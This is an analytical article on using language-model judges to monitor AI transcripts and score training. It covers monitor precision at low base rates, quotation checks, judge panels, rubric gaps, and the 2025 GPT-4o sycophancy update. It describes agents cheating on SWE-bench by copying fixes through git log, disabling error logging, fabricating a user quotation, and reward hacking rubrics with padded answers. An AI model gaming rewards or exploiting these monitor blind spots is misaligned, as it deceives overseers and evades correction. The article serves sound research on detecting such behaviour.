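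Most of the reasons approved by the judges that passed everything were true, so these judges weren't hallucinating. Reading more carefully would not have helped them, but rewording the criterion did. For the coding agent, the questions "Is the agent's diagnosis correct?" and "Would fixing what the agent names make the test pass?" can have different answers if the code contains two bugs.

### When one transcript in a thousand is bad

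A third of the responses in Dasu and colleagues' hand-labelled sample were hallucinations, and their 89% precision depends on that proportion. Suppose a monitor with nearly the same error rates (93% recall and a 5% false alarm rate) checks 100,000 transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. It would flag 93 of the 100 bad transcripts and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 1.8% of its 5,088 flags would be correct.

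At Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates on *AutoMonitor-Bench*, there would be 85 correct flags and nearly 36,000 false ones. In both cases, the false alarm rate affects precision far more than the miss rate does.

The raw flag rate of 5.1% again far overstates the true share, but a developer who knows the monitor's error rates can correct it. With base rate b, recall r and false alarm rate f, the flag rate q is

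q = rb + f(1 − b)

and solving for b gives

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, (0.05088 − 0.05) / (0.93 − 0.05) = 0.001, which is the true share. The formula is exact here because the error rates are known exactly, but in practice a developer has only estimates of them. The next table shows what happens if the developer assumes 93% recall and a 5% false alarm rate but the monitor's real rates are slightly different.

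| Real false alarm rate | Real recall | Flag rate | Corrected estimate (true share 0.10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 93% | 5.09% | 0.10% |
| 6% | 93% | 6.09% | 1.24% |
| 4% | 93% | 4.09% | −1.04% |
| 5% | 83% | 5.08% | 0.09% |

An error of ten percentage points in recall barely matters, but an error of one point in the false alarm rate makes the estimate either twelve times too high or negative. Dasu and colleagues' 93 negative examples only narrow the false alarm rate to between about 2% and 12%, so at this base rate the correction would be almost useless to a developer.

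Labelling more transcripts improves the estimate very slowly. To keep the standard error of the estimate to a fifth of the true share, the developer would need to know the false alarm rate to within about 0.02 percentage points. That takes roughly 1.5 million labelled harmless transcripts, many more than the monitor read.

Labelling the flags takes much less work. People labelling 1,000 flags drawn at random from the 5,088 would find about 18 bad transcripts, enough to estimate the number of correct flags with a standard error of around 23%. Dividing that number by the recall gives the number of bad transcripts. Recall is hard to estimate, because the seven bad transcripts that the monitor missed are scattered among almost 95,000 unflagged ones, and a random sample will rarely contain any.

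The correction is much more useful for common behaviour. If 30% of the transcripts were bad, a one-point error in the false alarm rate would move the estimate by less than one point, which is small relative to 30%. The correction also works better when the judge is better at telling bad transcripts from good ones, because the formula divides by recall minus the false alarm rate, and a small difference between them magnifies any error in the inputs.

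When a developer compares two models, the monitor's errors cancel out if its false alarm rate is the same for both, which isn't guaranteed. In DeShong and colleagues' study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged Qwen3-8B's answers 17.5 percentage points more often than Granite-4.1-8B's. The other four judges' flag rates on the same answers differed by 1 to 3.5 points, and none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. Either GPT-6.1 Sol detected something real about Qwen3-8B, or that model's style triggers its false alarms. A developer with only one judge wouldn't see the disagreement that raises this question.

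### Asking for quotations

One popular remedy for hallucination is to make the judge quote the passage on which it bases its verdict. *AutoMonitor-Bench* compared prompting for a verdict alone with prompting for a verdict and exact quotations.

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with quotations | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% |
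| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% |

All four monitors missed less. Three of them also raised many more false alarms, which narrowed the gap between their recall and false alarm rate and made them worse at telling good answers from bad. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both counts. In the 1-in-1,000 example, asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for quotations would produce 8 more correct flags and about 22,000 more false ones.

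The researchers suggest that a judge asked for evidence over-interprets whatever it can quote. That may be right, but the longer prompt also included instructions to give categories and severity ratings, and to look for "misbehavior-driven features" as well as misbehaviour. Searching for this broader set of signs could raise false alarms by itself. Some behaviours are also harder to quote than others. A bias that runs through a whole chain of reasoning may have no single passage that shows it, unlike an agent's command to delete a file.

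Asking a judge for a quotation also doesn't ensure that the quotation is genuine. *AutoMonitor-Bench* scored the yes-or-no verdicts, so its results don't show how many of the quotations were genuine. Ordinary software can search the transcript for the quoted words at almost no cost and reject the flag or send it back if they aren't there.

Searching the transcript for each passage the judge quotes reliably catches invented quotations. It doesn't catch real quotations that the judge has misunderstood, or behaviour that the judge failed to report, because then there is no quotation to check. The software should also record who wrote each passage. Anthropic's monitoring found an agent that made up a quotation from its user, and a plain text search would find those words in the transcript because the agent had written them there.

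In Proof-Before-Preference, a method from Tapwal and colleagues, the judge first writes short notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source. The program locks these notes, and the judge scores each summary from them alone, then combines the scores into a ranking. This made verdicts and explanations markedly more stable when the labels changed, presumably because the judge could no longer pick evidence to suit a conclusion it had already reached.

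Once the notes are locked, the judge can't correct mistakes in them, and anything they omit can't affect the score. For a long transcript, the notes are in effect a summary, with a summary's weaknesses. A text search for the cited passages before the program locks the notes would at least remove any invented passages.

### Checking one claim at a time

A judge's reason often contains several claims. For example, "The agent edited the test after its second failed run" contains three: that the agent edited the test, that it had two failed runs, and that the edit came after them. Software can check all three against the log of tool calls. These checks matter more for longer explanations, which have more claims that could be wrong. If each claim is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, an explanation with ten claims is entirely right only about 82% of the time.

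Claims about the outside world need to be verified with an outside source. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking the names of software packages against public registries, which would have helped with the invented imports that Erfanian and colleagues' judges readily accepted.

Checking that a package exists in a registry can still miss a fabrication. In Dasu and colleagues' tests, one model recommended a package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. A package with that name exists, but it does something unrelated. In 18% of the hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features, the model had written ordinary working code and attached the fictional name to it. The checker has to test the whole claim, including what the package is supposed to do.

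Using a second model for this is affordable if it checks only the flags. Checking ten claims for each of the 5,088 flags would cost about $1,800 at the 3.5 cents per check that Prasad and colleagues estimated for Gemini with web search. These checks can remove false alarms and false reasons, but they can't find the seven bad transcripts that the judge never flagged.

### Using several judges

Erfanian and colleagues' results show that the voting rule matters as much as the number of judges. The average judge in their three-judge panel caught about 22% of the planted errors. A majority vote would have caught only about 17%, because at least two judges accepted the other 83%. Majority voting amplifies the judges' most common verdict, which was usually wrong here. Flagging any code that at least one judge rejected would have caught 43%.

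If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, that last rule would have caught about 53% of the errors. It caught fewer because the judges tended to miss the same ones, as one would expect when some errors are harder to spot than others. All three judges also came from OpenAI, and a more varied panel might share fewer blind spots. Flagging on a single vote also raises the false alarm rate. Three independent judges that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts would together flag about 14% of them.

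A panel can instead raise precision if a second judge reviews only what the first one flagged. Suppose the second judge has the same 93% recall and 5% false alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. It would keep about 86 correct flags and 250 false ones from the 5,088 in the 1-in-1,000 example, raising precision from 1.8% to 26%.

That would be a large improvement for very little money, but it depends on the two judges making independent errors. If the second judge repeated half of the first one's false alarms, nearly 2,500 would remain and precision would be about 3%. Developers should measure this overlap on labelled transcripts before relying on a second judge. Agreement on unlabelled transcripts, like that in DeShong and colleagues' study, can't show whether the judges are both right or both wrong.

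### Spending human labels

Every remedy so far eventually needs people to determine what happened in some transcripts. DeShong and colleagues propose that experts grade answers without seeing the judges' scores, and that developers then compare how often judges agree with experts and how often experts agree with each other. The second figure matters because two dental hygienists may also disagree about what counts as unsupported. Grading blind prevents the judge's verdict from influencing the experts, as it may have influenced Dasu and colleagues' labels.

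People can also use labels to improve the rubric. Dasu and colleagues settled six rules for borderline cases this way. Under one of them, a model that warns that a task is impossible and then writes the code anyway has still hallucinated. Such rules take no extra effort to apply once someone has written them, but a developer should test the finished rubric on labels that weren't used to write it.

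Labels can also be used to train the judge. For *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on examples of insecure code and other permission violations in code. Its miss rate on these violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%. But the same trained judge missed 86% of the specification gaming in code.

After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the judge missed 70% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before any training. It was nearly perfect on insecure code, so a developer who tested it only on that would not have noticed the problem.

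## Why a judge misses behaviour its rubric does not name

Labelled examples improve a judge only on behaviour someone has labelled, and a rubric is similarly limited to the behaviour it names. A coding agent's run in which it switched off error logging scored 0.65, the same as an otherwise identical run in which it left logging on.

A rubric of K yes-or-no criteria can sort transcripts into at most 2ᴷ groups, which is 8 for three criteria and about a million for twenty. A more accurate judge puts more transcripts in the right group, but it can't distinguish transcripts within a group. If no criterion concerns logging, two runs that differ only in logging belong in the same group, whether the rubric has three criteria or twenty.

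Real judges are less strict than this. One might mark the closing message as inaccurate for leaving out the logging change, which would be a fair reading of "describes the changes accurately". Broad criteria catch some behaviour their author never thought of, but what they cover then depends on the judge's interpretation, which may vary between transcripts.

Bad behaviour can get past a judge in three ways, which need different remedies:

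- **The criterion is missing.** Nobody asked about logging. The judge would probably object if someone did, so one more sentence in the rubric fixes the problem.
- **The judge doesn't recognise the behaviour as bad.** The question covers it and the evidence is in the transcript, but the judge takes it for normal work.
- **The transcript contains nothing to point at.** The agent never ran the full set of tests, say, or a shopping assistant favours one supplier across thousands of conversations, although each recommendation is reasonable alone.

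### A look-up that the judge called routine

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether a judge recognises cheating. The benchmark SWE-bench tests whether an agent can repair a known bug in a real software project. The first evaluation of a model called iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated copies of the projects, whose version history still contained the official repairs. An agent could use `git log`, a command that lists past changes, to find the repair and copy it.

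The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the `git log` action from one transcript in which the agent had done this, and asked it to look for suspicious or problematic behaviour. The judge found none and called the action "a routine investigation step". When the researchers asked again with a description of the exploit, it flagged the action immediately.

A missing criterion can't explain the first answer, because the open question let the judge object to anything. Still, this evidence comes from one judge and one transcript, and the judge saw only the action. Programmers use `git log` all the time. It was cheating here because the history contained the answer and the agent used it. A judge that can't see either fact could reasonably call the command normal. With the full transcript, it might have detected the copied repair.

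The second answer is also weak evidence, because the description nearly gave the judge the verdict. The judge may have recognised the exploit, or it may have started treating any use of `git log` as suspect. The experiment did not include harmless uses of `git log` with the same description, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

A developer can give the judge some of this context in advance, for example by writing that the agent may not consult later versions of the project. But someone has to know that those versions are available, and the people who ran the evaluation apparently didn't. Zhong and colleagues built their tool for the earlier step of working out what to ask about. It compares groups of agents to find unusual actions.

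### Criteria that people settle only while reading

Developers could avoid many of these gaps if they could write a complete rubric before reading any output. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people have trouble doing this. They built a tool in which a language model proposes criteria, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine practitioners tried it, mostly on the task of extracting names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

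The practitioners' criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and later decided it was enough for most of them to be. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," had to rethink the rule on hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike".

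Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs, and they doubt that more time would settle them. That is a broad conclusion to draw from nine people, who had little time to revise their criteria. The narrower finding, that people revise their criteria as they judge, is easier to believe and matches earlier work on teachers who revise their marking schemes as they mark. A rubric that a developer writes before reading any of a new model's output is probably missing some criteria.

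Drift isn't always an improvement, though. Adding a criterion closes a gap, but relaxing "all" to "most" fits the standard to whatever the model does, which could weaken a safety criterion. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how far such changes are genuine and how far people are reacting to the particular outputs they saw. Some themes in its participants' criteria became less common after they reviewed outputs, possibly because concrete examples narrowed their attention. Language models that wrote criteria also tended to follow the outputs. A developer can guard against this by keeping the original criteria and only adding to them, but this makes the rubric longer and more expensive to apply.

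Reading outputs also reveals only the faults that appear in the sample. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first. That would help a rubric cover common faults, but a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 outputs has only a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 20.

To save time, a developer may want a language model to read the transcripts and write the criteria. *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025), a guide for practitioners, advises against this for the first pass. In its example, users keep complaining about "lag" and the model files the complaints under "performance issues", so the team never notices that slow responses are a recurring problem. The guide suggests making notes on 30 to 50 transcripts by hand before asking a model to group them. It offers no measurements, but a rubric could plausibly hide a problem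 this way even when it has the right category.

A criterion can also be too narrow. *ValiAssist* (2026) presents a tool that lets programming instructors correct a language model's feedback to students and build criteria as they go. In a preliminary study, the instructors couldn't tell whether a criterion would work beyond the case that prompted it, so they hesitated to apply it widely. The tool now shows which conditions matched and highlights the matching text. This helps instructors check the cases a criterion caught, but the ones it missed are harder to find.

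### Noticing what is absent

Omissions are a good test of how much a new criterion helps, because researchers can create them deliberately. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied judges that compare an AI-written medical note with the transcript of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes. The two notes in each pair are the same except that one leaves out a fact or contains an added or altered statement.

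The main measure is how often the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares two judges that each give a single yes-or-no verdict. One checks only whether the transcript supports everything in the note, while the other also checks whether the note omits anything important.

| What the judge checks | Score on added or altered content | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
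| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support only | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |

The 0.500 in the first row is the expected result when the criterion is missing. Deleting a fact leaves nothing unsupported in the note, so the rubric gives the judge no basis for distinguishing the two versions. More surprisingly, the second row shows that naming the fault barely improved detection, although the judge flagged far more notes both with and without deletions. It also became somewhat worse at detecting added and altered content. The best of the eight designs, which combined eight numerical scores, reached only 0.634 on omissions.

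*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) had found the same imbalance on a much simpler task. The researchers gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. An ordinary program can do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Three other models found nearly every line that the researchers inserted into poems, but scored between 30% and 74% at finding missing ones. All these models are from early 2025 or before, so the scores are outdated.

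Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to pick out the relevant parts of a text. A missing line leaves nothing to pick out. When they put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

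A judge catches omissions better when it can check whether each expected fact is present instead of asking whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues tested a system that listed the facts in a consultation, checked the note for each one, and flagged the note if any critical fact was absent. It caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a 2.7% false alarm rate. A single prompt that told the judge to work the same way, and gave it room to reason, caught 36.9% with a 6.2% false alarm rate. The single prompt cost under 5 cents a note, about a tenth as much as the first system when each consultation has one note.

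Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods almost always failed when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note. Extra reasoning without the list helped less. On a smaller set of pairs, it raised a plain judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670, while a system that checked facts one by one scored 0.786.

Most of these tests used one GPT-family model with its reasoning turned off. When asked to score support and completeness, a Gemini judge caught about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, but it was much better at catching added and altered content. People don't seem to miss omissions more than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors, whether or not they were omissions. The doctors' task was different, so the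 comparison is loose.

A judge can list everything the user's instructions and the developer's policies require of an agent, then look in the transcript for the action that meets each requirement. For example, it can check whether the agent asked before deleting a folder. But a step that nobody wrote down won't make the list, so the judge will still have no criterion for it.

Asking a language model to add a rubric's missing criteria may not help much. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models reviewed 240 answer keys, each of which had two wrong entries added, two valid entries removed, or no changes. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. A larger model narrowed the gap only by proposing many additions that didn't belong. A frontier model that could see all the candidate entries changed the ratio, but omissions were still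 harder to catch than wrong entries once its false alarms were counted. These percentages don't carry over directly to rubrics, which have no single complete version, but they suggest that a model asked what a rubric lacks could propose many plausible criteria without finding the one that matters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some faults only show up across many transcripts. Suppose a new version of a chat model praises the user's plan in 80% of its replies, up from 50% in the old version. A judge that reads one reply at a time can reasonably pass every reply. About 40 replies from each version would usually be enough to detect the difference, but only if somebody thought to count praise.

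OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI ran the update through test sets covering maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and experts talked to the model. The safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, though some covered high-stakes topics such as suicide. A small number of users also tried the update, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals in total.

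None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI knew about the problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. A behaviour can therefore be missing from the checks even when the organisation has written it down elsewhere. Such gaps are relatively easy to find, because someone can go through the policy and check which test, if any, covers each line.

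Results on the test sets generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on the list for hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the update, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

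The user ratings were a poor safeguard because people often like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this update, so it was partly checking the model against the same preference that may have caused the problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised more evaluations for issues beyond sycophancy.

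The sycophancy tests cover a fault that OpenAI has already seen. Letting testers' unease block a launch is more useful against faults nobody has listed, but it will sometimes delay a harmless update. The testers were right in this episode, but one case can't show how often such unease is justified. The episode also doesn't measure how well LLM judges perform, because people and user ratings did much of the judging. It does show that adding more measures won't reveal a fault if none of them tracks it.

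### Adding "flag anything else that looks wrong"

A developer worried about unlisted behaviour can end the rubric by telling the judge to flag anything else that looks wrong. This would probably catch the coding agent that switched off error logging, since a capable judge's training will have covered why logging matters.

Zhong and colleagues tested a similar open instruction on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The judges read full transcripts and used their own judgement about what counted as cheating. A second version of the prompt included six examples of cheating from the same benchmark. The table gives each judge's recall at a 5% false alarm rate and its AUC, the chance that it rates a random cheating transcript as more suspicious than a random honest one.

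| Judge | AUC, open instruction | Recall, open instruction | Recall, six examples added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no reasoning | 0.905 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 86% | 58% |

Stronger judges closed most of the gap here, and the improvement from 0.619 to 0.967 is good evidence that a judge can find behaviour nobody has described in detail. But the prompt named cheating as the target and ruled out modifying tests. Looking for "anything else" is harder because the judge isn't given the category. If only one transcript in a thousand were bad, fewer than 2% of the best judge's flags would be correct at these rates.

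The six examples helped GPT-4.1 but cut the strongest judge's recall from 86% to 58%, even though the prompt said the list wasn't exhaustive. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have focused the judge on particular patterns. They chose the six in under ten minutes and tried no other set, so better examples might not lower recall. Still, a long list of known faults could make a judge less responsive to a catch-all instruction that follows it. Putting the catch-all instruction in a separate call should reduce this risk, but requires the judge to read the transcript again.

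Broader instructions also tend to cause more false alarms. Fox and colleagues tested this on 300 medical texts labelled by physicians, none of which contained an omission. When they added an instruction to check for completeness, the judge flagged 97% of the faulty texts, up from 88%, but its false alarm rate also rose from 53% to 73%. The AUC stayed at about 0.8, so the judge was flagging more texts of both kinds without getting better at telling good from bad.

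A more specific instruction worked better. Fox and colleagues' production judge was instructed not to treat omissions as errors. Removing that instruction didn't help, but when they also told the judge to report omissions, it caught 26% of them instead of 13%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 12%. That false alarm rate is still too high for most monitoring, and the researchers had to know which fault to name in the prompt.

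On the Diplomacy corpus, a catch-all criterion with a 5% false alarm rate could add 320 false flags. Checking them would cost about $1,600 at the reading speed and wage assumed earlier, more than twice as much as having the judge read the whole corpus once. A developer may well accept that cost for a one-off audit, but probably not for every day's traffic.

The catch-all also works badly in a weighted sum, because it gives the same weight to everything from a misleading comment to a deleted database. It works better when the judge writes a note to a person and includes the passage that prompted it.

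For some faults, neither the extra sentence nor a stronger judge is enough. Claude Opus 4.6 called the `git log` action routine even though it was answering an open question; it needed facts about the project's history. A judge that reads one reply at a time can't notice that praise has risen from 50% to 80% of replies, whatever its instructions. Someone has to give it replies from both versions or count across its verdicts.

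## What training on an incomplete rubric does to the qualities it leaves out

A gap in a rubric does limited harm if a developer uses the rubric only to measure a model. The judge might fail to record that a coding agent switched off error logging, for example, but the score doesn't make the agent more likely to do it again. Training on the rubric, however, changes the model in whatever way raises the score. If a scored quality competes with an unscored one for the same resource, such as space in an answer or effort spent checking it, training shifts that resource towards the scored quality.

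### Ten units of effort

Suppose a model divides ten units of effort between thoroughness (*a* units) and checking facts (*b* units). The true value of its answer is √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on either adds less than the one before. The rubric scores only thoroughness, as √a.

| Thoroughness (a) | Fact-checking (b) | Rubric score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
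| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If a model that splits 10 units of effort evenly moves them all to the quality the rubric measures, its rubric score rises from 2.24 to 3.16, but its true value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. The same rubric would work well for comparing models that all split their effort evenly. A model with 20 units would score 3.16, compared with 2.24 for a model with 10, and its true value would also be higher.

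Training on the rubric can help at first. A model that begins at 1 and 9 puts too little into thoroughness, so training first moves it towards the best split and only later past it. Most of the damage comes late. Moving from 5 and 5 to 8 and 2 brings nearly two thirds of the possible gain in rubric score but less than a fifth of the possible loss in true value, which is an argument for stopping early.

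Even a criterion with a small weight helps the neglected quality. If the rubric scored √a + 0.25√b, the highest-scoring split would be about 9.4 for a and 0.6 for b, with a true value of 3.83. That recovers half of the loss. The exact share depends on the square roots, which make the first bit of fact-checking very valuable.

### Two general results

The economics paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in employment. It explains why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In one version of the model, a worker divides attention between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. The worker cares only about the total amount of work, and without a bonus will still do some and is willing to divide it as the employer prefers. The employer gets nothing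 of value if the worker completely neglects the unmeasured task. Any bonus on the measured task, however small, leads the worker to give it all their attention. Among pay schemes that are linear in output, the best is therefore a fixed wage.

This holds only if the two tasks compete. If doing one made the other easier, a bonus for the measured task could improve both. The remedy is also hard to apply to training, because a model can't learn from a reward that never varies. The nearest equivalent is weaker training, with fewer steps or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

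Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about rewards that omit something. Their model has L attributes that people care about, and utility rises with each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a fixed constraint limits how high they can go together. The reward counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

Their first theorem is that if an optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, and get a higher reward, so the state wouldn't be final. In the toy case, fact-checking falls to zero.

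Such an outcome can still be tolerable if the minimum isn't too bad. The second theorem gives a condition under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. For any utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which roughly means that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state impossible or worth less than u. Fully optimising any incomplete reward then leads to a state worth less than u, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute, along with some technical assumptions, guarantee compactness.

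The toy case has a floor of 3.16 because fact-checking can't fall below zero. Leaving tidiness out of a coding rubric probably has a similar floor. Leaving out the safety of the user's data could be much worse, since an agent can destroy a lot of data while making a test pass.

Several of these assumptions can fail in real training. The theorems assume a fixed constraint, but training can make a model more capable. In the toy case, a model that grew from 10 units of effort to 20 and spent them all on thoroughness would have a true value of 4.47, the same as before. Some qualities don't compete. For example, clearer reasoning can make an answer both more complete and more accurate. Real training also stops after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, usually well short of full optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among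 several that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason. Whether a particular rubric does harm in a particular run therefore needs to be measured.

### Rubric scores that rose while answers got worse

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found the same rise and fall as in the toy case in an experiment reported in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps on 6,400 chat prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The rubric score kept rising, but the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of chat questions, rose from 61.8% to a peak of 70.8% and then fell, averaging 67.4% over the last 200 steps. Training still improved the model overall, but a developer who watched only the rubric score would have missed the decline.

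Xia and colleagues sorted the criteria into five broad qualities, such as factual reliability and communication style. Each prompt's rubric covered two to five of them. The data included criteria about conciseness, but scores on those criteria fell steadily while the total score rose. A quality can therefore suffer even when some criteria cover it, if other criteria carry much more weight.

A rubric score can also rise because the judge gives credit wrongly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates this problem from that of an incomplete rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the criteria that each judge had newly marked as met.

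During medical training, the share of new credits that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Using a stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. When the three frontier models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without a rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

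The content of the rubrics offers a plausible explanation. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or that something undesirable is absent carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

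The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once. They didn't test the explanation directly by retraining with more criteria against errors and padding.

They also propose a warning signal that needs no second judge. It compares the probability the model assigns to a set of answers with and without the rubric in its context. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the frontier panel's rubric score. The signal is useful for noticing when a weak judge has stopped helping, but the panel's score is based on the same rubric, so the signal may give no warning about a quality the rubric omits.

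### Missing criteria or bad addition

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger decline and attributes much of it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and never used in training, that test whether the answer gets the main decision right, for instance by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. The researchers then changed how the reward combined the criteria.

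| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

As in the coding example, a weighted sum lets a model make up for an important failure by meeting easier criteria. In one case, a user wrote only that their baby had a fever. The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

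The researchers also tested this incentive without training, by editing the untrained model's answers and recording how the reward changed. Deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while mentioning an extra relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. A developer could run this kind of test on a new rubric before training on it.

Changing the aggregation recovered only 32% to 38% of the lost appropriateness. The rest is hard to attribute to the way verdicts were combined within a group. The researchers note that none of the criteria prohibited burying the decision under unrequested material, and even their best reward still gave credit for added material across groups. Missing criteria and additive scoring probably both contribute to the remaining loss.

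A penalty for drifting from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to also stop the learning. Like the fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a penalty that strong protects the unmeasured quality by removing most of the incentive.

Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers can't fully explain the rise. They suggest that the writing model may work new material into its answer instead of appending it, which would reduce the trade-off between scored and unscored qualities.

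These measurements of "true" quality also come from LLM judges, which can disagree. When two judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, both usually preferred the untrained model in medicine, GPT-5.6-luna in 94% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of cases, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 1%. The evidence for a decline is therefore much stronger in medicine than in science.

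### Repairs to a fixed rubric

Xia and colleagues tried to protect neglected qualities by standardising each quality's score within a group of answers, then averaging the standardised scores with equal weight. This raised the late-training win rate on Arena-Hard from 67.4% to 72.5%. The gain was smaller on medical prompts, where the weights were already more balanced. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler method, leaving out random criteria at each step so that the model can't rely on any one of them. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, dropping half the criteria gave a win rate of 69.5%.

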